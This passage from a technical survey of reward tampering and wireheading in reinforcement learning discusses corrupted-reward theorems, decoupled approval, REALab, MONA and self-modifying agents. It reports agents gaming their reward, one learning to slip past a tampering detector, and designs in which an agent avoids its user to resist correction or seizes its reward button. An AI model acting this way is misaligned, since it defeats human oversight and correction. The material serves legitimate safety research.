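In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so in that state $C_s$ maps every true reward to 1. The model represents deliberate tampering, a faulty sensor and a badly chosen reward function in the same way, so corruption is broader than tampering.

"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" measures failure by *regret*, the amount of true reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for its environment. Its *no-free-lunch theorem* states that if an agent can't rule out any true reward function or any corruption function, the worst-case regret of every policy is at least half that of the worst policy.

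The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image in which good and bad change places. Suppose the office robot observes a reward of 0.8 per step when it vacuums and 1 when it caps the sensor. Two offices would produce exactly these observations:

| | Observed reward | True reward, ordinary office | True reward, mirror office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuuming | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Sensor capped | 1 | 0 | 1 |

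The robot can't tell which office it is in. Over 100 steps, a robot that always vacuums loses nothing in the ordinary office, but in the mirror office it collects 20 when it could have collected 100, a regret of 80. If it always caps the sensor instead, its regret is 80 in the ordinary office and zero in the mirror office. Splitting the time equally gives a regret of 40 in each. No policy can get its regret below 40 in both offices, because any true reward it gains in one it loses in the other.

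A person finds the mirror office absurd because they have other reasons to think that a cap doesn't clean floors, but the robot has only the number to judge by.

Telling an agent that corruption is rare doesn't help it much. Everitt and colleagues construct a set of environments in which at most two states are corrupt and high rewards are plentiful. They consider an agent that uses the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward. Even this agent can have nearly the worst possible regret, because it settles on whichever state looks best on the evidence, and that state may be corrupt.

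An ordinary reinforcement learner observes the reward of a state only while it is in that state. If a shower short-circuits a robot's reward sensor, all the robot's evidence about the shower comes through that faulty sensor. *Decoupled* feedback lets an agent learn about one state while it is in another. The robot could leave the shower, go to the kitchen, and ask somebody there whether showering is part of its job.

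If at most $q$ places corrupt the feedback, and the robot can ask about the shower from more than $2q$ places, most of the answers must be right, because at most $q$ can be wrong. With one corrupting place, for example, three places to ask from are enough. A single place that the robot knows to be safe, such as the laboratory that built it, is also enough. When every state satisfies one of these conditions, the agent can learn the true reward function in finite expected time.

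The paper compares several sources of information on this basis. The agent could receive careful human evaluations in the laboratory. It could receive stories about human life almost anywhere, and they can describe nearly any situation. Watching a person who knows the goal is less secure, because the person's actions mostly give information about nearby states. If a robot misreads people's gestures in one room and gets no evidence from elsewhere to correct the mistake, it may conclude that they want it to stay there. Combining sources is safest. People do this too, learning values from pleasure and pain, from watching others, from stories and from their parents' judgements.

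The vote works only if errors depend on where the agent is when it asks. A supervisor with a consistent prejudice will give the same wrong answer in the kitchen and in the laboratory. Independent checks can also be expensive. Kumar and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a trading firm and subtly alters the program that values its holdings. The owners could expose this by selling everything, but doing so regularly would cost too much. Meanwhile, they might believe they own \$1 million in assets that would sell for \$10.

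If no extra source is available, some randomness helps. A *quantilising* agent tries every state, lists those whose observed reward is above some threshold, and picks one at random. The shower is on the list, but so are many honest ways to earn a high reward. If at most one state in a thousand is corrupt, the average regret is at most about 0.06 per step, on a scale from 0 to 1. This assumes that high-reward states are common and that the agent can stay in whichever one it picks. There is also a version for agents that can't stay in one place, but it is considered impractical because it would need far too much data and computation.

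### Asking about one action while taking another

Human feedback is the part of the reward process most exposed to tampering, because the agent often has to interact with the people who provide it. Kumar and colleagues describe a personal assistant that learns from its user's satisfaction. It could earn higher but still sincere ratings by steering the user towards addictive games, since a user who depends on them has more predictable preferences and is easier to please.

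*Decoupled approval* applies the idea of asking from elsewhere to single actions. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), a supervisor scores each proposed action for its overall desirability, including its long-term effects. If the supervisor scored every action before the agent carried it out, no action could corrupt its own score, but the agent would have to wait for approval at every step. To avoid the wait, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy at each step. It carries out one, $a$, and asks the supervisor about the other, $k$. Training then adjusts the policy using only the score for $k$.

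Suppose the manager would give vacuuming 0.8 and capping 0, and that putting on the cap adds 10 to whatever score the robot receives next. Under ordinary training, the robot receives 0.8 after vacuuming and 10 after capping, so it learns to cap. Under decoupled approval, with a robot that still chooses each action half the time, the averages are

$$\text{vacuuming: } 0.8+\tfrac12\times 10=5.8,\qquad \text{capping: } 0+\tfrac12\times 10=5.$$

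The cap inflates both scores by the same amount, because the robot's question doesn't depend on what it has just done. Vacuuming therefore correctly stays ahead by 0.8.

In the version of the method called policy gradients, each score $\tilde d$ changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ in proportion to $\tilde d\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)$, where $\pi_\theta(k\mid s)$ is the probability of drawing $k$ in state $s$. If tampering adds an amount $c$ to the score, its average contribution is

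$$\mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)]=0.$$

The expectation splits into a product because the agent draws $a$ and $k$ independently. The second factor is zero because the action probabilities always add up to 1, so making one action more likely makes others less likely, and the changes cancel on average. The supervisor doesn't have to notice the tampering or disapprove of it.

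The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the score of every possible question, which Uesato and colleagues consider too strong for many real settings. The assumption fails if an action raises only its own score. Suppose the cap adds 10 to questions about capping and nothing to questions about vacuuming. If the robot tries the cap half the time, capping averages 5 against 0.8 for vacuuming and wins. If it tries the cap only one time in twenty, capping averages 0.5 and vacuuming still wins. Uesato and colleagues suspect, but haven't proved, that a weaker guarantee holds when such actions are rare enough. If tampering always overwrites the feedback with the same constant, the robot can't learn anything from it.

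### The test in REALab

Testing for tampering requires an environment where an agent can reach its own feedback. Most simulators deliver the reward through a channel that nothing inside the simulation can touch. Kumar and colleagues removed that channel from a three-dimensional simulated world to build REALab, where the feedback exists only as the distance between two blocks on the floor. The agent can push, carry or throw the blocks. Moving one corrupts the next reading, while moving the other, which serves as the base, corrupts all later readings. The experimenters still know the true reward but use it only for evaluation.

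In the test task, small apples are worth 1 each. A large apple worth 10 is behind a door that the agent can unlock by standing on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the reading ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
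|---|---|---|
| Learns from the true reward, bypassing the blocks | 6% | 14.8 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |

The baseline agent in the first row had nothing to gain from disturbing the blocks, but still did so in 6% of episodes. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched this rate and lost little of the return. The Q-learning version, which learns a value for each action instead of adjusting the policy directly, did somewhat worse.

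Penalizing an agent for detected tampering can teach it to evade the detector. The detector caught every episode of tampering by a standard agent it had not been trained on. But when the researchers trained a new agent against it, that agent learned to turn back and forth between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered without setting off the detector in 46% of episodes. A detector may be more useful for deciding whether to deploy a finished system, although one that the agent has learned to evade would give the designers false confidence.

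The results for decoupled approval are encouraging partly because they held even though the blocks don't strictly satisfy the proof's assumption. But each figure comes from only two training runs, and the supervisor was a neural network that had learned from the true reward. A human supervisor would have to judge actions that the agent never took and whose results nobody saw. Each agent also needed answers to roughly 100 million questions, far more than people could give. The theory covers only agents that learn about each state separately, so it doesn't establish what a neural network would do in unfamiliar situations.

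### Short-sighted agents with far-sighted supervisors

Much of the improvement in the table appeared even without decoupling. The plain approval agents asked about the action they had just taken, so they could profit from tampering, but they tampered far less often than the standard agent because they were *myopic*. Training gave them credit only for the current step's score, which is the same as setting the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0. They gathered apples as intended and grabbed a block only when their route happened to bring them close to one.

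In 2025 Google DeepMind proposed this combination as *myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval*, or MONA. The agent learns to choose the action with the best immediate score, and the supervisor considers the future when giving that score. A far-sighted robot would fetch its cap from the cupboard to get later rewards, but under MONA later rewards don't reinforce the steps that led to them. The robot would take those steps only if the supervisor approved of each one, and a supervisor who wants clean floors has little reason to approve of fetching the cap.

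This moves the burden of planning to the supervisor. If the robot tries a better cleaning route and the supervisor can't see why it is better, the supervisor will score it poorly and the robot won't learn it. The supervisor may also approve a series of harmless-looking steps without seeing where they lead.

Myopia doesn't stop an agent from putting on a cap within arm's reach, and larger actions extend that reach. Uesato and colleagues expect practical approval-based systems to choose among large actions, such as instructions to a lower-level controller, because people find these easier to judge than individual motor commands. A single instruction could then cover the whole trip to the cupboard, including putting on the cap, so such an agent would need decoupling as well as myopia.

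## Agents that judge plans by a world model or by their present goals

Decoupled approval and short-sighted training leave the agent pursuing a score but are meant to remove its incentive to tamper. Other designs change what the agent pursues. If the office robot judges every plan by the plan's predicted effect on the floor, using the standards it holds today, it gains nothing by faking the reading or rewriting the reward program, however high the resulting score.

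### The same plan with two scores

In the earlier example of the office with muddy shoes, vacuuming brings at most 0.8 per step and the discount factor is 0.9, so steady vacuuming is worth 8. The robot discovers that it can rewrite its reward program to return 1 whatever the camera records. The rewrite takes one step, and the robot can vacuum during that step. Afterwards its reward no longer depends on the floor, so we can assume that it parks in a corner and the office stays filthy.

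If the robot scores this plan by the reward it will receive, using whatever program is running at the time, the plan is worth

$$1+0.9+0.9^2+\dots=10.$$

If it scores the plan by the program it has now, it counts 0.8 for the step it spends vacuuming and nothing for the filthy office after that:

$$0.8+0.9\times 0+0.9^2\times 0+\dots=0.8.$$

The robot predicts the same future in both calculations. Under the first standard, the rewrite scores 2 points higher than honest work. Under the second, it scores 7.2 points lower, without anyone having to forbid or penalize it.

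Brian Tomasik (2014), who writes about reducing suffering, reached this idea informally. He suggests that an agent wireheads if it evaluates its utility after an action rather than before. An agent that understands tampering well enough to do it on purpose can also foresee that it would then stop working on the things it cares about, so tampering is a loss by its present values. Simpler agents might wirehead by accident, like a light-seeking robot that presses itself against a bulb forever, but they would get little else done. Tomasik concludes that wireheading may be uncommon among capable AIs, though he isn't confident and mentions having heard of real systems that wireheaded themselves.

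His argument works for an agent whose goals already concern the outside world, but being capable doesn't give an agent such goals. The reward-seeking version of AIXI still uses the delusion box, because it presently values a higher reward. So foresight isn't enough. A designer also has to give the agent a goal about the world, which prevents the cap on the sensor, and make it keep judging by that goal when it considers changing itself, which prevents the rewritten program.

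### Utility computed from a learned model

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, addresses the first requirement. He starts with the example of his dogs, which he can't see or hear. Based on his mental model of the house, he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges that they are reasonably happy. When he watches a film, he uses the false observations to update his mental model of a make-believe world without changing his model of the real one.

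Hibbard's agent does something similar in two steps. From its history $h$ of actions and observations, it first finds the program $q$ that best explains that history, with a preference for short programs. The program has internal states that stand for things the agent can't see. The agent then works out how probable each sequence $z$ of internal states is, and averages the utility over them:

$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z).$$

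For the robot, $z$ would include the dirt on the floor. The robot has learned that a capped sensor always gives a clean reading, so a clean reading with the cap on gives no information about the dirt and doesn't raise the robot's estimate of the utility.

Hibbard tests the design in a small world of three true-or-false variables. The variables cycle through a fixed sequence of seven states, with a 1% chance at each step that the sequence slips. The agent can see two of the variables and earns utility by correctly guessing the third. It also has a delusion box that lets it set both observations to any values it likes. The agent leaves the box alone because using it would make the agent miss the next slip, lose its place in the sequence and guess less accurately.

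In his other example, the agent has to predict a variable that is redrawn at random every fourth step and keeps its value in between. An agent that observes the variable is right on three of every four steps and half the time on the other, so its average utility is 0.875. If the box is always on, the agent can only guess, and its average utility falls to 0.5.

In both examples the agent declines the box because it needs information, but an agent doesn't always need to observe. The agent in the second example needs to look only once every four steps, just after the redraw, so it could use the box the rest of the time without missing anything it needs to know. Hibbard points out that in a fully predictable world, an agent with an accurate model has no reason to keep observing. An agent that doesn't need to observe gains nothing from the box, but it also has no reason to avoid it.

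He also acknowledges that he has two examples but no proof for a broad class of agents. Since the agent has to learn its model, the designer can't write the utility function in terms of that model beforehand. The designer has to supply a description, such as "John Smith is healthy", and hope it matches the right part of the model the agent learns. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching.

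### Three agents that can rewrite themselves

An agent that declines the box today might still rewrite its utility function so that it would enjoy the box tomorrow. Hibbard proved that his agent won't do this if it changes itself only when the change is a strict improvement. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines what happens without that condition.

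In their model, each action has two parts. One affects the world, and the other picks the agent's utility function for the next step. (Picking a new policy works in almost the same way.) Their example is a chess program that submits its moves as text and finds a bug in the interface. Instead of a knight move, it can submit a command that sets its own utility to 1 forever.

Whether the program does this depends on how it values plans, particularly which utility function it applies to the future and whose behavior it expects there. The last two columns of the table show how the three possibilities apply to the office robot.

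| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects later actions to follow | Value of steady vacuuming | Value of rewriting while vacuuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have by then | Either the present or the changed policy | 8 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present policy | 8 | 8 |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | The policy it will have after the change | 8 | 0.8 |

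The hedonistic agent rewrites itself so that its utility is always 1, because this gives a total of $1/(1-\gamma)$, the highest any plan could bring. After that it may care only about surviving to enjoy that utility, or it may not mind being switched off. Everitt, Filan and colleagues don't work out when each would happen.

The ignorant agent judges plans by the right standard but mispredicts their results. It expects to keep vacuuming after the rewrite, so the two plans look equally good to it and it may choose either. It doesn't want to deceive itself, but it could wreck its own circuits without seeing why that matters. Designers who assume that an agent's actions affect only the outside world typically build such agents.

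A theorem shows that whatever the realistic agent turns itself into will, in every situation that actually arises, act as well by the original utility function as the original agent would have. This holds because the agent gives every observation some probability. If a successor would act worse after a certain observation, the agent expects strictly less value from becoming that successor than from staying as it is, so it won't choose it. The theorem is stronger than Hibbard's result, which showed only that one of the best policies doesn't modify itself. That is true even of the ignorant agent, which might pick a different best policy. The theorem still allows useful changes, such as faster code that makes the same decisions.

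However, the theorem assumes that the agent knows what each change to itself would do. It also protects only the utility function, not the observations that go into it. A realistic chess program won't set its utility to 1, but if its utility is the reward it observes, it may alter the program that reports the result of the game. The chess program therefore also needs something like Hibbard's design.

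A more serious problem is that a realistic agent protects a mistaken goal just as carefully as a good one. If its designers got the utility function wrong, the agent will resist their attempts to fix it. If the agent is supposed to revise its utility function as it learns, it has a reason to make itself stop learning.

### Whether the agent accepts correction

Everitt and colleagues apply the same reasoning to an agent with a reward function that people update from time to time. They trace the method, *current reward function optimisation*, to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 design for a program that can rewrite any part of its own code. At step $k$, the agent imagines the states that would follow from a plan and scores all of them with the reward function it has at that moment. If $\Theta_t$ stands for the settings of the reward function at step $t$, such as the weights on rocks and diamonds in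 the small grid of the previous section, the agent maximises

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k)\qquad\text{instead of}\qquad\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t),$$

where $S_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $m$ is the last step.

This can make the agent contradict itself. It might push rocks into the goal area for a while, have its weights corrected, and then push the same rocks out to make room for diamonds. How it handles this depends on whether it plans for the correction.

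One version, which is the same as the realistic agent, takes later changes into account. On the grid, the program rewards rocks by mistake until the agent visits the user. This agent foresees that a corrected successor would undo its work, so it avoids the user, leaves the weight squares alone and gathers rocks. It has a reason to resist correction.

The other version plans as if it will choose all its future actions by its present weights, so it has no reason to avoid the user or to seek out the weight squares. On this grid it gets corrected and collects diamonds, as the designers wanted. It makes the same mistake about its future as the ignorant agent, but here the mistake is useful because it lets people change the agent's goal.

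However, this agent won't protect its reward function from accidents. An office robot of this kind wouldn't try to stop its manager from reprogramming it, but it wouldn't try to stop a leaking pipe from doing so either. It also wouldn't seek out the manager to get a mistake corrected. Everitt and colleagues think the choice of design depends on whether it matters more to protect the function or to be able to change it. They also cite work suggesting that Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns what the best action would be regardless of what the agent does next, may naturally ignore later changes. The same work suggests that some variants of SARSA, another standard algorithm, which learns from the actions the agent goes on to take, may naturally account for them.

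Both versions need the reward function to be private, meaning that others can't read it, because otherwise the agent could gain by changing what they read. The version that plans for corrections also needs the function to give the agent no information about the world, because otherwise the agent could provoke an update just to learn something from the user's reaction.

### A test with trained agents

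For years this work consisted of theorems and small worked examples. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) turned it into a procedure for neural networks. Every experience a network learns from changes it a little, even though a network in training doesn't usually consider plans to rewrite itself. The method therefore treats each experience as a proposed change to the agent and checks whether the present agent would approve it.

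The agent keeps a model of its reward and an estimate of future return. When it receives a reward that differs from its model's prediction, it makes two copies of itself and trains both for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without. It then simulates how each copy would behave and scores both with its present estimates, which stay frozen during the comparison. If the copy trained with the new experience scores lower, the agent discards that experience.

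One of the tests uses a version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid with a switch that raises the observed reward for a rock from −1 to 10. Once the switch is on, an ordinary learner pushes rocks. Under the new method, the copy that learns from the inflated reward also learns to push rocks, but rocks are still bad according to the frozen estimates, so the agent rejects the experience. Across four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, with ten training runs each, the method ended up performing about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, while the ordinary learners exploited the faulty rewards.

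If the agent's estimate of a policy's true return is never off by more than $\epsilon$, the agent is also guaranteed to reject any experience that would lower the true return by more than $2\epsilon$, and never to reject one that would raise it by more than $2\epsilon$. This guarantee covers one decision at a time, so many small losses could still add up.

A good evaluator is therefore essential, and the experiments gave the agents a lot of help with it. The agents first had to learn from data with no hacking in it. For the gridworlds, the researchers collected this data in versions without the loophole. For the robots, random movements were enough, because they were unlikely to trigger the loopholes. A robot arm, for example, had to stay in one small region for 15 frames in a row to earn a bonus of 50. The main experiments also used the environment's true dynamics to simulate the copies.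 In a gardening task where stepping on a bucket makes every square look like a watered tomato, the researchers supplied a model that the bucket couldn't corrupt. So the results are good evidence that present values can screen out a corrupted reward, but weaker evidence that an agent can keep its own picture of the world accurate.

### Learning the goal from rewards

The approaches so far all start with a goal, or with clean data from which to learn one. Everitt and Hutter wanted people to be able to teach an agent a goal by rewarding it, without giving it a reason to fake the rewards. In *value reinforcement learning*, the agent treats each reward as evidence about an unknown true utility function. It has two sets of beliefs.

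The first, $B$, predicts what will happen. $B(s\mid a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to state $s$, and $B(r\mid s)$ is the probability of observing reward $r$ in that state, taking into account any tampering with the sensor.

The other, $C$, is about what people want. $C(u)$ is the probability that $u$ is the true utility function. These beliefs produce their own prediction of the reward, $C(r\mid s)$, which is the combined probability of all the candidates that give state $s$ the value $r$. When the agent observes $r$ in state $s$, it discards the candidates that disagree, which leaves $C(u\mid s,r)$. Write $\bar u(s,r)$ for the average utility of $s$ under the candidates that remain, weighted by their probabilities. The value of an action is then

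$$V(a)=\sum_s B(s\mid a)\sum_r B(r\mid s)\,\bar u(s,r).$$

Every remaining candidate gives $s$ the value $r$, so $\bar u(s,r)$ equals $r$, and the agent still behaves exactly like a reward maximiser.

Everitt and Hutter illustrate this with a chess program that is unsure whether it should win. It considers two candidate utility functions. The first, with probability 2/3, assigns −1 to a lost game, and the second, with probability 1/3, assigns 1. Both assign 0 to a neutral position. The program can lose on purpose and rig its sensor to report a reward of 1. It would then treat that reward as evidence that its makers want it to lose, despite having rigged the sensor. Because a reward of 1 in a lost game rules out the first candidate, the program values this plan at 1 and prefers it to the neutral position.

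The remedy is a constraint. The agent may take an action only if, in every state that could result,

$$B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s)\quad\text{for every reward } r.$$

The reward the program expects to observe has to match the reward it would expect from its beliefs about what people want. The fixed sensor fails this requirement, because $B$ assigns probability 1 to a reward of 1 and $C$ assigns it only 1/3. Losing with an honest sensor meets the requirement but has an expected value of $\tfrac23\times(-1)+\tfrac13\times 1=-\tfrac13$, so the program now prefers the neutral position.

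The theorem that the agent doesn't wirehead follows from a cancellation. Let $C(r\mid s,u)$ be 1 if $u$ gives state $s$ the value $r$, and 0 otherwise. By Bayes' rule,

$$C(r\mid s)\,C(u\mid s,r)=C(r\mid s,u)\,C(u).$$

The constraint makes $B(r\mid s)$ equal to $C(r\mid s)$, so it can take that term's place. Adding up over all the rewards then gives

$$\sum_r C(u\mid s,r)\,B(r\mid s)=C(u),$$

because each candidate gives $s$ exactly one value. On average, then, the agent expects the reward to leave its beliefs about what people want where they were, and the value of an action becomes

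$$V(a)=\sum_{s,u}B(s\mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s).$$

The agent now ranks its actions by its present beliefs about what people want instead of by reward, though it can still learn from the rewards it receives. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk. Deciding to open the fridge shouldn't change your belief about whether there is milk inside, but seeing the milk should. The constraint excludes actions such as taping a picture of milk over your eyes as you open the door, and the designer doesn't have to list them in advance.

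They tested the agent in a toy model with 20 states, each combining one of five conditions of the world with one of four conditions of the sensor. The sensor could report the reward accurately, reverse its sign, always report −3 or always report 3. There were seven possible rewards and ten candidate utility functions, and the agent could go directly to any state. An ordinary reinforcement learner always chose a state where the sensor reported 3. The constrained agent worked out its beliefs $C$ from two states where the designers knew the sensor was accurate, and under most settings the constraint allowed it to choose only states with an accurate sensor.

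This shows that the algebra works on a problem with one action and one reward. The theorem requires $B$ and $C$ to agree exactly whenever the sensor is accurate. Beliefs learned from experience would rarely match exactly, so a strict test might forbid every action. Everitt and Hutter leave open how much mismatch the theorem allows and how to extend it to a series of actions.

### When the goal or the model is wrong

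All these designs depend on the agent's model of the world, which Hibbard considers acceptable. In a short note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), he replies that an agent with a bad model will have much simpler problems than wireheading. His example is that if he mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer, he may shoot himself while drying his hair.

That is a fair answer for large, obvious errors. But an agent that searches for the plan with the highest predicted utility will tend to find plans whose utility its model overestimates. Suppose the robot's model is accurate except that it treats a carpeted floor as a clean one. The error would hardly affect a robot that only vacuums, but a robot that searches for the best plan would carpet the office.

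Improving the model can also change which behavior is rewarded, if the reward function reads the agent's internal beliefs. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that is 90% confident the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. The old model might store this belief as (0.9, 0.1), and its replacement might store the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the old model would favor the opposite behavior after the switch, though nothing in the world has changed. An agent that plans for such changes may therefore try to keep its old model, while one that ignores them won't.

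It also matters whether a goal is about the floor or about what the robot will believe about the floor. As long as the robot updates its beliefs honestly, both goals give a plan the same score on average, because the robot can't expect to become more confident that the floor is clean just by looking at it. If it can edit its memory, the scores can differ. A plan to plant the belief that the office is spotless scores 1 by the robot's future beliefs and 0 by what its present model predicts for the floor. Tomasik notes that people have some natural protection against this kind of self-deception, since an animal running from a predator can't decide to believe that it is relaxing on a beach. A machine with access to its own memory might lack that protection, so it has to judge the edit by the beliefs it had beforehand.

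Even a utility function over states of the world can lead an agent to tamper with its sensor, because the sensor is part of the world. Everitt and Hutter describe a utility function that equals whatever the sensor reports, and an agent that has it will tamper. An agent learning its utility function can't easily rule this one out, because it agrees with every reward the agent will ever observe. They suggest that such functions might not matter if they have a low enough prior probability. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) instead proposes that the agent be pessimistic about what its reward is. If it can't tell whether its reward is the number typed at a keyboard or the satisfaction of its operators, it should value tampering by the less favourable explanation. Tampering then scores badly, because it wouldn't satisfy the operators.

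Even if the goal refers to the right part of the world, the agent may still change that part in ways nobody wanted. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that the wireheading problem neatly disappears once an agent maximises a utility function, after many attempts to patch a reward maximiser have failed. But somebody still has to specify the utility function, and an agent meant to satisfy people has to identify them in its model first. It might then give them a drug that makes them easier to satisfy. The plan would score well by the agent's present goals, even with accurate sensors, an accurate model and an unchanged utility function.

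## What training produces compared with what the reward favours

The arguments so far concern what a capable planner would do with a given goal or reward. But engineers usually train their agents, and training doesn't always produce the policy with the highest return. The office robot may leave the cap alone because it never tried it during training, even though using it would increase its reward. It may also keep tampering with its reward even though finishing the job would earn it more.

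### An exploit the agent never tries

Take the muddy office again, where vacuuming brings 0.8 per step and holding the cap over the sensor brings 1. Suppose the robot uses the cap with probability $p$ at each step, and that a single parameter $\theta$ sets this probability, with $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. Policy-gradient training moves $\theta$ in the direction that raises the average reward, at a speed proportional to

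$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\big[\,p\times 1+(1-p)\times 0.8\,\big]=0.2\,p\,(1-p).$$

If the robot uses the cap half the time, this is 0.05. If it uses the cap one time in a million, the figure is 250,000 times smaller. Over 100,000 steps, about nine in ten such robots would never use the cap, so they would learn nothing about it.

Textbook theorems guarantee that some learning algorithms find the best policy, but they assume that the agent keeps trying every action in every situation. A robot in a real building can't do that, because some actions, such as driving down the stairs, could wreck it.

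Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, built a broader argument on this in 2022. He claimed that reward is not the optimization target of a trained agent, meaning that the agent won't come to want reward for its own sake. In his account, reward strengthens the computations that led to it. If somebody presses a button to reward a robot for putting trash in a bin, the robot gets better at noticing trash and grabbing it. Even if it later learns that the button produces the reward, its decisions still come from computations about trash, so it has no reason to press the button. A clever robot would also foresee that pressing the button would turn it into a robot that neglects trash. The realistic agent of the previous section refuses to set its own utility to 1 for the same reason.

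Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that seek it, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward. If an agent gets reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training also selects for approaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected people for spreading their genes, but few people make that their aim in life.

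Steven Byrnes, who models the brain as a reinforcement learner, gives a similar account but pays more attention to what happens after the first trial. He imagines an agent that gets reward whenever somebody presses a button. It will probably want the button pressed, and may try to seize it. But it won't necessarily want to short the wire behind the button, even if it understands the wiring perfectly, because it judges that plan by its value function, which rates button presses highly but has learned nothing about shorted wires. If it shorts the wire once, the value function updates and the agent will want to do it again. Byrnes compares this to an addictive drug, which he doesn't think people can get hooked on just by understanding it well.

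The strength of the pull after one trial depends on how fast the agent learns. Suppose the office robot values steady vacuuming at 8 and the untried cap at 0. It holds up the cap for one step, receives 1, and can then go back to vacuuming, so its new estimate of the cap's value would be $1+0.9\times 8=8.2$. A robot that adopts this figure outright will use the cap from then on. A robot that moves its estimate only halfway towards the new figure will value the cap at 4.1 and go back to vacuuming. It would need six trials in all before it valued the cap more than vacuuming.

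A reader objected to Byrnes that an agent would want the button itself only within a narrow range of intelligence. A very simple agent would be happy with a video of the button, a smarter one would want the real button, and one smarter still would follow the wire to its own reward circuit. Byrnes replied that no reward follows the video, so the agent would learn that it isn't the real button. He also argued that caring about the button isn't a mistake that more intelligence would correct. The first reply assumes that the agent keeps learning while in use, which many deployed systems don't.

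Whether training finds an exploit depends a lot on how close the exploit is to what the agent does anyway. In REALab, the blocks that carried the feedback were easy to bump into, and standard learners usually ended up tampering with the feedback. Metoyer cites a 2026 experiment by Hilda Osei, with a cleaning task much like the office one, in which a trained agent gamed a cheap sensor for nearly the maximum reward but never achieved the real objective. By contrast, in tests by Opryshko and colleagues, random movements rarely triggered the robot arm's faulty bonus.

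### Agents that can foresee an exploit

A planning agent can choose the cap without ever having tried it, if it has a model of the office and can predict that a capped sensor will produce a reward of 1. The agent that Cohen and colleagues describe also has a reason to try the cap for the first time on purpose, to find out what its reward depends on.

Turner accepts that AIXI would seize its reward, but he doesn't think AIXI resembles the systems that people train. He limited his 2022 argument to methods in which a network picks actions without planning ahead, and guessed that the answer for other systems depends on how much of their computation goes to searching through plans as they act. It also matters how the search scores plans. If the robot scores them by predicted reward, the cap gets 1 the first time the robot considers it. If the robot uses a value function learned from experience,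 as Byrnes supposes, the cap's score depends on that experience and may be 0. Cohen's argument applies to the first kind of planner and Byrnes's to the second, so both can be right.

Even an agent that doesn't want reward could have a reason to tamper. *Clarifying wireheading terminology* notes that an agent's reward function isn't necessarily its ultimate goal, so changing the function isn't the same as changing the goal. The robot that cares about trash knows that whoever holds the reward button can reshape what it cares about. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner contributed to the 2022 essay, remarked that such an AI would probably want control of the button just to protect its values. The manager who wants the button back would have much the same problem whether the robot wanted reward or wanted to protect its values. Turner's argument is about an agent's motives and doesn't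 show that trained agents will leave the reward process alone.

Language models have since weakened one of his reasons. He had argued that an agent forms its values early in training, before it knows anything about reward. In *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, he concedes that a language model has already read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen its existing thoughts of reward. He still predicts that ordinary training won't spontaneously produce an agent that pursues the signal itself, and he has said what would prove him wrong. When it could have only one, the system would have to choose a higher signal over a finished task more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks. It would also have to try to influence the signal, and do all this without having been told to maximise reward. In one experiment that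 he counts as support so far, a language model almost never rewrote its own reward function.

His readers disagreed about how much this matters. One thought that current models want to "solve the task", in a sense that includes tampering with the test code but perhaps not short-circuiting the reward. Another asked why the difference matters, since it shows up only when a system can overwrite the reward number itself. The reply was that it affects what developers should work on. If AIs will want the literal signal, securing the reward function becomes more urgent, and developers can worry less about AIs learning some unrelated goal. Another reader argued that literal reward-seeking is quite plausible because many people would try wireheading if it worked reliably.

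This is hard to settle by watching what systems do. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* notes that a model may cheat on a test because cheating earned reward in training, or because a sound reward taught it to be persistent and it now persists where it shouldn't.

### A capped reward and a reset button

Metoyer's experiments show a mismatch in the other direction. The agents could have received more reward by doing the task, but they failed to learn it once they had an easy way to get reward.

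The main task, DoorKey, is a small grid on which the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In a second task, KeyCorridor, the agent has to finish by picking up a ball within 270 steps. Finishing at step $t$ out of $T$ earns a task reward of $1-0.9\,t/T$, so a quick solution earns almost 1. Failing to finish earns 0.

Since an untrained agent rarely reaches the goal by chance, Metoyer added a second reward modelled on appetites such as hunger. The agent has three needs, for exploring, grasping and opening, each a number between 0 and 1. The reward at each step is the fall in a combined drive, $D$:

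$$D(h)=h_{\text{explore}}^2+h_{\text{grasp}}^2+h_{\text{open}}^2,\qquad r_t=D(h_t)-D(h_{t+1}).$$

All three needs start at 0.5, so the initial drive is $3\times 0.25=0.75$. Each need grows a little at every step. A new view lowers the need to explore by 0.1, picking up an object relieves the need to grasp, and opening or closing a door relieves the need to open.

Over an episode, all the intermediate values cancel:

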